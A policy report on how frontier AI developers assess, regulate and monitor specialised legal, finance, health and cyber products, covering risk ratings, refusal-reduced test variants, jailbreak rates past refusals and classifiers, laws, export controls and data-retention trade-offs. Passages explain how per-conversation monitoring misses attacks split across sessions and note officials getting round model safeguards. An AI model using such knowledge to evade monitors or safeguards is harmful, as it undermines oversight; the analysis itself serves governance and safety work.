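GPT-5.6-Cyber is a much clearer case for a new assessment, because its training changed both its skill and its refusals. OpenAI evaluated the model before launch and rated it High, not Critical, but its only explanation was that the model had improved on some tasks it was trained for, though not enough for a Critical rating.

The rest of OpenAI's announcement makes that conclusion harder to judge. OpenAI used the model to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control. It also found three critical flaws in a widely used database and a way for an untrusted phone app to gain extra permissions. It found two flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to bypass one of the engine's internal barriers.

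These are unknown flaws in important, well-defended software, which seems to match part of the definition of Critical, but the definition also requires a model to work without human intervention. The announcement doesn't show how much OpenAI's researchers directed the searches. The V8 attack was also less complete than Astra's, since an attacker would have needed a further step to escape the browser. OpenAI had kept Sol below Critical partly because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack alone. High is therefore a plausible rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but readers would need the system card to check it.

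OpenAI released this model, which it had trained to refuse less, without that card. It promised the card "at a later date", and it is unclear whether the card has since appeared. The delay was unusual. In August OpenAI issued a card for updated versions of Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the day it released them. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date as Astra's release, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers another update of general models in October.

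The delay in publishing the card probably didn't break OpenAI's rules. The framework commits OpenAI to release its results for "major deployments" but sets no deadline, and OpenAI could argue that a product for vetted customers isn't a major deployment. But a card that arrives months later is much less useful to a customer deciding whether to give the model access to its network.

OpenAI did better with the next version, whose launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November), links to a system card. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws and Sol for 166, both using the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

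Each retrained model received the same rating as the general model it came from. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, like Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical, like Astra. The ratings are broad and measure what a model can do, largely apart from whether it is willing to do it, so training can take a model from refusing almost every advanced request to completing almost every one without changing its rating.

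### Testing the version that customers receive

Under its framework, OpenAI measures a model's capabilities by testing a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This may require making a separate variant. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

This makes sense for a threshold, because if a model can't build an exploit even when it never refuses, removing its refusals shouldn't make it Critical. But once a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the developer has to show that they work, and whether they work depends on which ones the customer's version has.

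A safe result from the default version can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that a classifier stopped the answer. Only the first of these carries over for certain to a version with fewer safeguards. Suppose that 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past a model's own refusals, which is what OpenAI's test implies for Astra, and that an outside classifier misses 5% of those. The second figure is invented. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is

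0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%.

Without the classifier, the rate is 8.5%, or 20 times as high. A test of the default version would give the lower rate, which is accurate for that version but would mislead anyone using the looser tier. In practice, prompts that get past the model may also tend to get past the classifier, so the combined safeguards would be weaker than this calculation suggests.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra exposed a fault in the model's trained refusals only because they included a variant without the biological classifiers.

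Published results can also lead the public to overestimate what the default version of a model will do. OpenAI notes that the hacking results it published for Astra came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one. Even a model's name may not identify which version a result describes. In August, ChatGPT used one release of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work used an older one with the same name.

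A developer therefore needs at least two tests of a domain product that could pose a severe risk. It should test a version that rarely refuses, to find out how dangerous the model could be, and then the exact product, to find out whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. The second test should include the product's instructions, connectors and typical documents, because documents alone can weaken a model's refusals. Where a tier has neither strong refusals nor live screening, OpenAI's framework allows the company to argue instead that monitoring will catch misuse before it becomes too harmful, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Testers can't check that last claim by sending prompts to the model, so they have to examine how users are vetted.

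### What the frameworks leave out

A model that gives a tenant disastrous legal advice will fall far below all of these thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It also tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, impossible on that scale with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. People got bad legal advice long before 2021, and an appeal or a negligence claim can often remedy some of the damage. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

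Damage to financial markets is harder to dismiss. If thousands of agents running on the same model all sold the same assets at once, the losses could plausibly reach OpenAI's figure within minutes. This risk falls outside OpenAI's three tracked categories. It would also be hard to measure in advance, because testing one agent can't show how thousands would behave together.

Some omissions are closer to the frameworks' purpose. Anthropic's July text has no threshold for hacking, even though the company restricted Mythos Preview in April because of that danger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, noting that the earlier version had a Critical level for content that could persuade almost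 anyone to act against their own interests. He also cited an evaluation generated by OpenAI's own o3 model, which included a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research topic. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level for harmful manipulation. A very persuasive model would be useful to a company selling financial products, so OpenAI's omission could matter for domain products as well as for politics.

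Developers still have good reason to leave most professional harms to other reviews. A committee that had to approve every contract tool would have less time for weapons and hacking, where one mistake could cause irreversible harm. Its members would also be less qualified than lawyers and bank supervisors to judge the risks in a lease or a credit memo. When a mistake harms one client, the developer can learn from it and correct the product.

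The argument depends on those other reviews taking place. For severe risks, OpenAI and Anthropic have published who decides and roughly what they look for. Neither has published a comparable procedure for deciding that a legal or financial product makes too many serious errors to sell. A product can therefore pass the safety framework without anyone having decided whether its advice is good enough. If a developer tells a law firm that a product was "assessed under our framework", it means the product was assessed for catastrophic risks, not for the quality of its legal work.

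### Outside assessors

Outside assessors have examined some security versions, but the frameworks don't require outside assessment of every one. OpenAI commits to independent tests of a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Astra's system card includes evaluations of the model's behaviour by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. Government institutes received one domain version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the security laboratory Irregular compared another, GPT-6 Cyber, with Astra. The launch announcement for GPT-5.6-Cyber mentions early customers but no outside assessor.

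External reviewers examine Anthropic's Risk Reports. A review is required only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. These are strong conditions, but the reviewers assess the company's reasoning about groups of models, so they could review a report well without examining the finance templates.

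Neither company's framework calls for an outside safety test of legal and financial configurations. Vals AI's benchmarks measure the quality of answers, but they don't test whether a connector leaks one client's files to another or whether the documents make the model easier to misuse. A bank that wants independent tests for those risks will probably have to pay for them.

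## Legal duties to test, report and limit a domain product

A developer can change its own safety framework but not the law. Some legal duties apply to the model however customers use it. Others depend on the use, so few duties may apply when a model summarises a lease and many when the same model helps decide who gets a mortgage. Retraining the model mostly affects the first kind of duty, and selling it to a new profession mostly affects the second.

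### EU duties on the model

The EU's AI Act treats GPT-6 Astra as a general-purpose AI model and Astra for Law as an AI system. The company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

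Providers have additional duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

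A developer that builds its own model into a product must meet the duties for both the model and the system, according to PPC Land. OpenAI would have both sets of duties if it sold Astra for Law in the EU. Harvey normally has only the system duties when it builds on an OpenAI model without retraining it.

Providers can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a report on why each model's remaining systemic risk is acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that reasoning, such as further training or access to new tools. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

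The Code allows a lighter process, without outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests and create no materially different way for a disaster to happen. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk.

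Astra for Law would probably pass this comparison with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5.6-Cyber would almost certainly fail it against GPT-5.6 Sol because it writes better exploits and refuses far fewer requests. Under the Code, unlike in OpenAI's risk ratings, weaker safeguards count as a difference even when ability stays the same.

### When retraining makes another company the provider

A company that retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. Slaughter and May explain that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power as a rough measure, so a company normally becomes a provider only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

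Suppose that a legal technology company spends 3 × 10²³ operations retraining a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁶. Its share is

(3 × 10²³) ÷ (3 × 10²⁶) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The threshold in this case is 10²⁶ operations, so the company would need about 333 times as much training to reach it. The example is realistic for a start-up. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 chips for about two months, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

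Developers often don't disclose how much computing they used to train a model. If a company retraining the model can't reasonably estimate the figure, it can use fixed thresholds instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The job in the example would reach 9% of the higher threshold but would be nine times the lower one. The same job could therefore give the company more duties if the original model did not pose systemic risk.

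Even above the threshold, the company mainly has to document its own changes and the data it added. The Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on the original developer's paperwork.

However, computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, and someone could presumably remove them deliberately with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A court could decide that training below that threshold had significantly changed the systemic risk, but a company planning a product now will probably rely on the one-third figure.

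The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a developer's own later training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. OpenAI's duties for Sol, including the duty to keep the documentation current, therefore extend to GPT-5.6-Cyber if it offers that version in the EU. An outside company that did the same retraining would probably have no duties for the model. The difference makes some sense, since OpenAI knows how it built Sol and already has the staff and records to assess it.

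### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must give the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. National Law Review lists the report among the duties already in effect.

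SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they decide what counts, so each of them partly determines when its own legal duties apply. A configuration such as Astra for Law probably doesn't count, because the weights are the same. It's less clear whether switching off the classifiers for some customers counts, because the law defines a model as a "machine-based system", which could include the safeguards around the weights.

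GPT-5.6-Cyber looks like a substantially modified model on any ordinary reading. Under the law, a model is deployed once any third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so selling only to vetted customers still counts as deployment. OpenAI therefore probably had to publish a transparency report by launch day. The report didn't have to be a system card, and OpenAI could argue that its launch announcement was enough. But the announcement's explanation of the risk rating has little detail for a summary of the assessment and its results.

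Compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer words its own safety framework. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. OpenAI believes it complied and says its safety report for the model clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). California's justice department would not confirm or deny an investigation.

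Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the EU Code, and the company still uses its Preparedness Framework as well. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A promise made only in a voluntary document is probably much harder to enforce, although a developer must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

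The legal documents are broader in some ways. OpenAI's includes harmful manipulation, which its voluntary Preparedness Framework leaves out, though the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels for it. The legal document also counts a risk as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

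SB 53 leaves out much of the misuse that matters for a security product. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step would fall outside that part of the definition. OpenAI's legal framework does cover help for human attackers, and the EU Code treats such help as a systemic risk.

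The governor signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same test of a "substantially modified" model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

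An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The office has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also supervises banks and insurers in New York, so it will oversee both the developers and many of their finance customers. But the bill excludes falls in share prices from the damage that counts towards a catastrophe, so if trading agents crashed the market, investors' losses on their shares wouldn't count.

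The state fines are small for companies of this size. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act also lists high-risk uses, for which the duties apply to the system rather than the model. These uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping judges research or interpret facts and law. The provider must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Customers must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the system's logs.

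None of these duties had begun by December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). Euronews (2025) had reported the credit-scoring delay when it was still a proposal.

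The high-risk categories cover only some uses within each industry. The credit rule protects individuals, so a bank's use of one of Claude's templates to write a credit memo about a company isn't high-risk, but using the same template to decide on a person's mortgage may be. Fraud detection is exempt. Astra for Law isn't high-risk when a law firm uses it to prepare a case, but a version that OpenAI sold to judges for the same research would be.

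Products already on sale when the duties begin get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. Developers replace the models behind their products every few months, so the grace period may not last long. A bank that wanted to keep the grace period would have a reason to stay on an old model, even if the new one made fewer mistakes.

The postponement also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If OpenAI built a credit product on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but a bank using the product would remain under national supervision. If the bank built its own credit tool on an OpenAI model, its national financial supervisor would normally oversee the tool too. National authorities also remain responsible for AI for courts and for products such as medical devices.

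Companies that sell systems producing text, images or audio in the EU must already mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from the start. An exception for ordinary editing help may cover a tool that tidies a contract, but probably not one that drafts it.

### Health products

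OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for consumers, who can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month for hospitals, insurers and health technology companies. Different laws can apply to the same medical record depending on which product holds it.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. If an insurer gives Claude a patient's file, Anthropic becomes a "business associate" under HIPAA. It must sign a contract limiting its use of the data, secure the file and report breaches, and the government can penalise it directly. If the patient uploads the same file to ChatGPT Health, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to OpenAI, but consumer protection law does, and a federal rule requires many health apps to tell users about breaches. Some states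 add their own protections. The EU gives health data special protection whoever holds it.

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends mainly on what it is for. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device unless an exemption applies. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can check the basis for each recommendation themselves and that the software doesn't analyse medical images. This exemption doesn't cover ChatGPT Health because its users are patients. OpenAI says the product isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, but regulators can also consider how a company advertises a product and what the company knows about how people use it.

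Anthropic avoids much of this law by starting Claude for Healthcare with claims, billing and similar paperwork, because software for those tasks isn't a medical device. But since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Claude can collect the records and compare them with the insurer's policy, but it can't make that decision. An insurer would also have to make sure that the professional does more than approve Claude's draft, since the law requires the decision to rest on the patient's own circumstances.

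### Banks, investment firms and lawyers

Financial regulators mostly supervise the firm that uses a model rather than the model's developer. US law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons. A language model can write a plausible list of reasons afterwards, but those may not be what caused its recommendation. A bank that used Claude to sort loan applications would therefore need a method whose reasons it could verify. Similarly, an investment adviser who recommends an unsuitable fund has breached a duty to the client, whether the idea came from a colleague or from Claude.

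EU rules on financial technology, in force since January 2025, make banks fully responsible for what they outsource. A bank's contract must require the supplier to help after an incident and, for important functions, must also give the bank the right to inspect the supplier and a workable way to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore take on duties by contract that the law doesn't place on them directly. If a supplier refused an inspection, the bank might have to buy elsewhere.

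Lawyers also remain responsible for the work they do with AI tools. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI holds lawyers who use it to their existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty toward courts. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Under federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, and judges have fined lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot invented. Astra for Law failed its research test so often that a lawyer could hardly defend an unchecked filing by pointing to the product's legal index.

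These professional duties help the developer, because a licensed person has to review the output and take the blame for errors. But while a court can punish a lawyer for a careless filing, it has no general power to make OpenAI test a legal product before launch. If thousands of lawyers relied on the same faulty index, each court would consider only the case before it.

### What contracts can and can't pass to customers

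Developers use contracts to shift some of the remaining duties to customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires expert review in fields including law, finance and healthcare, but only when the output goes to consumers. This requirement doesn't cover a bank's internal credit memo, even if the bank uses it to refuse a loan.

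The AI Act can also move duties to a customer. A customer that turns a general product into a high-risk one, for example by using it to score borrowers, becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original developer must normally cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product isn't to become a high-risk system. A bank could therefore have to meet the provider's duties without the documents it needs because of a sentence in the developer's usage policy. The July 2026 changes allow fines for failures to cooperate but keep this exception.

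Disclaimers and contracts don't always remove a developer's legal duties. Under the Act, a product's purpose depends partly on its instructions and advertising, so a developer that sold a template for approving mortgages couldn't avoid the resulting duties by banning credit decisions in its terms. A developer also can't transfer its duties for the general model to a customer that only uses it, and a hospital can't waive Anthropic's HIPAA duties by contract.

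A contract between a developer and its customer also doesn't bind the people the product harms. Under a new EU directive, due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The maker can't exclude that liability by contract. The directive covers injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective health product might have a claim, while someone who lost only money because of a faulty credit score would have to use other laws.

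### The June 2026 export controls

The US government can also stop a developer from offering a model to some or all of its customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By 13 June, the Commerce Department had ordered the company to block foreign access, which forced it to shut the models down, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

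The government then loosened the order in stages. By 27 June it was allowing access again but controlling which companies got it (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). After a review, the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), less than three weeks after the episode began.

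Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discussed these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Their likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. Regulations under the Act let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first making a general rule. The June order appears to have used this power, judging by its name and the department that issued it.

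The least certain legal question is whether using a model counts as an export. The Commerce Department has traditionally held that software isn't exported when a foreign customer uses it on a US server without receiving a copy. Anthropic's customers don't receive Claude's weights when they ask it a question, but the government could argue that they receive controlled technical information in the replies, at least when the subject is hacking or weapons. A company would have trouble testing this in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

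OpenAI's limits were based on an agreement, which needs no export order. Ruwitch and Simon report that the company agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. But the government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate.

The order applied to the models regardless of their users' industry. A foreign bank with a harmless accounting tool built on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model along with everyone else, however thoroughly the tool had been tested. Customers that depend on a new model therefore need a tested alternative.

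### The rules applied to four products

The table assumes that each developer sells its product in both the EU and the United States. Most entries are inferences from the rules, because neither company has published a legal analysis of each product.

| Product | EU duties on the model | California transparency report | Main duties on the use | Rules still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law | Those for GPT-6 Astra, with updates if the added tools change the risk | Probably no new report, since the weights are unchanged | Lawyers must check the work and protect clients' information | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, if OpenAI offers it to judges for legal research |
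| Claude for Financial Services | Those for the Claude model it runs on | Probably no new report | Banks must explain credit refusals and answer for outsourced work | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, if it scores individuals |
| Claude for Healthcare | Those for the Claude model it runs on | Probably no new report | Anthropic and its customers must protect patient data, and in California a qualified professional must decide refusals of care | EU high-risk duties from August 2028, if it becomes a medical device that needs outside certification |
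| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Those for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a new risk assessment before release | Probably due at launch | Testers need the system owner's permission under computer crime law | New York's reporting rules from January 2027 |

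## After release: monitoring, client confidentiality and wider access

A developer can meet every legal duty at launch and still not know how customers use the product afterwards. The most direct way to find out is to store their conversations with it and search them for signs of misuse. Law firms and banks often can't allow that, because the conversations contain their clients' confidential information.

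### Why monitoring and secrecy conflict

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An honest administrator could ask either question.

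A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much it helps to connect such questions. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to ask a certain kind of question. After one such question, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about one in 5,000. If each question is an independent clue, ten of them multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the chance to about 9%. After 14 questions it is 62%. If the user asks each question in a separate conversation, a system that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't get beyond the first estimate of one in 5,000.

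Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality, and they also worry that clients' information could lose its legal protection in court if they share it with an AI company. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* reviews the early US rulings. In February 2026 a federal court in New York held that a defendant's own use of a consumer AI account, without his lawyers' involvement, wasn't protected. A federal court in Colorado later approved terms that let parties upload confidential material to an AI tool only if the contract barred the provider from keeping the material beyond what was necessary to provide the service.

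Anthropic believes its commercial terms meet this standard, though it notes that no appeals court has ruled on the question. A lawyer could reasonably ask whether 30 days of storage for safety monitoring is "necessary" to review a contract, and probably wouldn't want a court to decide that in a client's case.

Banks have similar problems. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds another supplier to hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Rules may also limit who can see non-public information, even just to check a safety alert.

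### Retention terms compared

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse even under zero data retention, because the law requires it to report them.

Eligible law firms get these terms only through the API. Riley describes a weaker promise for ChatGPT Enterprise, under which no human reviews the work by default, but OpenAI may still store it. The first firms used Astra for Law in ChatGPT and Codex, so the weaker promise presumably covered their work in ChatGPT.

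OpenAI has been more cautious with its security variants, and in April it warned of possible limits for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Yet according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI offers zero data retention, subject to approval, to eligible customers of that general model, which has a Critical hacking rating. The difference makes sense if OpenAI relies on Astra's refusals to stop most attackers and needs records more when a model refuses less.

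Anthropic bases its retention terms on the model. *Covered Models* lists six models (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos) and sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days wherever customers use them. A law firm that summarises a lease with Fable therefore starts with the same retention terms as a programmer looking for software flaws.

| Product | Retention terms | Main exception or limit |
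|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law | Zero data retention through the programming interface for eligible firms | In ChatGPT Enterprise, the promise is no human review by default |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI may restrict zero data retention | The warning in April didn't amount to a complete ban |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days by default | Eligible customers can temporarily have zero data retention for internal business use |
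| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | At least 30 days by default | Only approved partners can use these models |

A customer with zero data retention can also turn on storage for a single workspace, a separate area within its account, and use Fable there (Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*). For example, a law firm could use Fable for its own marketing and an older Claude model for clients' work.

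Zero data retention also doesn't cover every part of a domain product. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it excludes skills, the API's built-in connector feature, and the tool that runs code on Anthropic's servers. Claude for Excel isn't eligible either. Anthropic's legal and finance products rely heavily on skills and connectors. The company warns customers not to assume that its system will block features that aren't covered, so an employee could use one and store client data at Anthropic without noticing.

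Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag is another exception, and the company may keep it for up to two years. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, warns that AI providers in general often keep abuse-detection logs for 30 days, even when the model itself stores nothing, and that human moderators may read them.

### The commercial cost of Fable's terms

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the 30-day rule, which it introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. It still considered the records essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

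Mowshowitz lists Fable's retention terms among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, along with customers' dislike of recent Opus models, competition from GPT-6 Astra and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which he considered disappointing by the company's standards. With so many causes, the revenue figures can't show how much the retention rule cost Anthropic.

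Anthropic changed its data retention requirement at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but they can now keep it in their own cloud accounts under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

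Until that arrangement is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, though real-time classifiers still apply. For these customers, Anthropic is therefore going without records that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may trust them more than others, or it may have accepted some extra risk to keep their business.

### What developers can check without storing conversations

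A real-time classifier can screen a request and block the answer without storing either. OpenAI's existing checks under zero data retention work on one interaction at a time, so they can catch an explicit request for help with an attack but may miss one split into harmless-looking questions. Keeping no data also makes mistakes harder to study. If a classifier wrongly blocks a lawyer's question about a fraud trial, the developer can't review the question unless the lawyer sends it in.

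Account signals, such as unusual login locations or a sudden jump in usage, can reveal a stolen password without anyone reading a conversation. OpenAI gives ChatGPT Enterprise customers records of logins, administrator actions and Codex use. Account signals are much less useful against a dishonest employee who logs in from the usual office and asks a normal number of questions. A careful thief could also imitate the account's usual pattern.

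Customer-held logs are meant to recover the missing history. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store its records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse and stolen credentials, and send alerts to the customer's staff. The customer has to choose each protection separately, so using its own encryption keys doesn't by itself rule out human review by Anthropic.

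OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August and planned to start rolling it out in September. OpenAI would receive an alert's category and severity but not the conversation, and could use that information to decide whether to act against the account.

Both systems depend on the customer to investigate honestly. A bank has good reason to catch an employee planning a fraud, but a criminal who sets up a front company can ignore the alerts. OpenAI's severity signal offers some protection against this because OpenAI learns that something is wrong. Separate logs may also make it harder to connect an attacker's accounts at several companies.

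Support for Anthropic's system comes mostly from organisations that can afford to run it. More than 100 customers helped design it, including several of the largest US banks, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. A law firm with ten lawyers might have nobody qualified to review the alerts. Customers also lose some functions. Anthropic's hosted service for agents doesn't run under the system's zero-retention version, so a bank that wanted an agent to close its books overnight would need to run the agent elsewhere.

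Audits can check whether a developer keeps its promises. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of each time its staff read flagged content, and customers with a feature called Access Transparency can inspect it. Reading regulated data requires approval from two people. The log helps a law firm find out whether anyone at Anthropic has seen a client's documents, but it can't show whether the automated system flagged the right ones. Audits of users' activity are also limited, because they usually find misuse after the harm is done.

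### How access widens, narrows and ends

OpenAI offered Astra for Law only to selected firms in September 2026, but two months later it allowed every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access, without guaranteeing approval (OpenAI). These customers include the drug company Moderna and the retailer Lowe's, so the tool's users may now include contract managers and human resources staff, most of whom, unlike lawyers, don't have a professional licence they could lose.

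Banks also need OpenAI's approval before they can use its finance product, according to Fortune (2026). For government agencies, approval is closer to automatic. OpenAI promises every verified government entity Daybreak Blue, its access level for most security defenders, at half the usual price, though they still have to request the more permissive Daybreak Red. Approving a whole class of customers is faster than judging each one, but it relies more on each agency to control its own users.

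Customers can also narrow access. At launch, OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so administrators had to choose whether to enable it. Administrators can also limit the websites and programs it may use, or require a person to approve important actions. For a law firm, these settings may matter more than the developer's vetting because they can keep a tool away from the files of a sensitive case.

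A developer can also withdraw a privacy term while still offering the product. Anthropic reserves the right to change or end the temporary zero-retention arrangement for Fable, including in response to misuse. Its page on these terms specifies no threshold or notice period. A firm in the middle of a trial could then have to choose between letting Anthropic store its work and moving to an older model.

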